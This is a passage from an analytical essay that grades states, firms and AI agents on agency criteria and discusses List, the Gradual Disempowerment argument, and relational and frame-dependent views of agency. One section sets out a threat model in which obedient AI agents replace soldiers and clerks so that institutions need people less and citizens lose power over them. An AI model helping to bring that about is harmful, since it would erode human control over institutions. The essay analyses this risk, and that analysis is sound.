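The table supports this distinction. The state's grades are highest where it can draw on resources, time and large numbers of people. The single AI agent has almost the opposite profile, with a 3 for generality and 1.5 for efficacy. The two may be the same broad kind of thing, but on present evidence a state is mostly a means of getting things done and an AI agent of working out what to do, which is also why combining them could matter so much.

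The cases give less support to the idea that a state runs the same way whoever is in charge. Tax collection and air-sampling flights fit that idea, but the choice of a blockade in 1962 depended heavily on who was president. The comparison between building a state and copying an AI agent also has limits, because South Korea needed decades to build a modern state, far longer than it takes to copy an agent.

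### Institutions that need people

The main objection to treating states, corporations and AI as one family is that, as List pointed out, groups depend on their human members and AI systems need not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence keeps institutions roughly in line with human interests. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and workers spend it on things that people want. Governments need taxpayers and clerks, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

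If AI systems could do all this work, the institutions would still function, but they would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues draw an analogy to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them. The analogy is good, though oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

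The table doesn't show any of this because we counted soldiers and clerks as part of the state, so its dependence on them doesn't lower its autonomy grade. A government that replaced them all with obedient AI agents might keep all its grades, and perhaps gain half a point for goal-directedness because fewer officials would be defending their own departments. Its citizens would still have lost much of their power over it, but the grades wouldn't reflect that because they measure how capable an agent is, not whom it serves.

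All three AI cases in the table depend heavily on people, who set the tasks, sign the leases and pay for the computing. AI systems could come to operate without people, but for now these people can switch the agent off from outside, whereas a state's soldiers are part of the state and can refuse to obey.

### Agency as a relation

Timaite and Castelle would reject the whole table. In *Agents without Agency*, they argue that agency isn't a property an entity has by itself, and that talk of "increasing" agency in AI makes no sense. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On their view, something is an agent when others treat it as one, above all when they hold it accountable, meaning that people can praise or blame it, it has rights and duties, and it has to answer for what it does.

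They suggest that anyone who uses an AI agent ask two questions. Would you blame it for a failure? Would you give it a present and expect one back? If these sound absurd, they think, the software isn't yet an agent in the full sense. They also suspect that companies have a motive to persuade the public that their software acts on its own, since this may make it easier to avoid blame when something goes wrong.

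Part of the table already fits this view, since autonomy depends on who else can give orders and efficacy depends on what others allow. If Andon Labs signed the shop over to a company that Luna controlled, Luna's autonomy would rise without any change to the model. A seventh row for accountability would also be informative, and all three AI cases would score close to 0 on it. A court can fine Intel or the plumber, and other governments can hold a state to its treaties, but any penalty for Luna's conduct falls on Andon Labs.

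But other grades don't depend on what anybody thinks of the agent. Luna failed to look up its rule on lateness, and it would have failed whether people regarded it as a manager or as a tool. The relational view also makes agency too easy to acquire, because an advertising campaign could turn a chatbot into an agent by persuading people to treat it as one. Timaite and Castelle could answer that the treatment has to be consistent or backed by law, but a law that made chatbots answerable for their mistakes wouldn't improve their planning.

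Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take a position in between. They think agency is a capacity of the system, but that measuring it requires first choosing a reference frame, which means deciding where the system ends and what counts as the source of an action, a real goal and adapting. (Their example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees raises the same problem about goals as Dennett's lectern.) These choices do affect the results, but calling them arbitrary, as the paper does, goes too far, because some boundaries predict behaviour much better than others.

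The small firm scores higher than the single AI agent on autonomy only because we counted the owner as part of the firm but the user as outside the AI agent. If we counted the owner as outside the firm, the firm's autonomy would fall to 1 or less. If we instead counted the user as part of the AI agent, the agent's autonomy would rise to about 3. With either change, the AI agent would match or beat the firm on all six criteria.

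A hairdresser and the user of an AI agent differ in how much of the work they do themselves. The hairdresser cuts the hair, while the user describes a job and leaves the agent to do it. This difference can change. A salon owner who left the bookings, prices and hiring to an AI agent would be more like Andon Labs than like a hairdresser.
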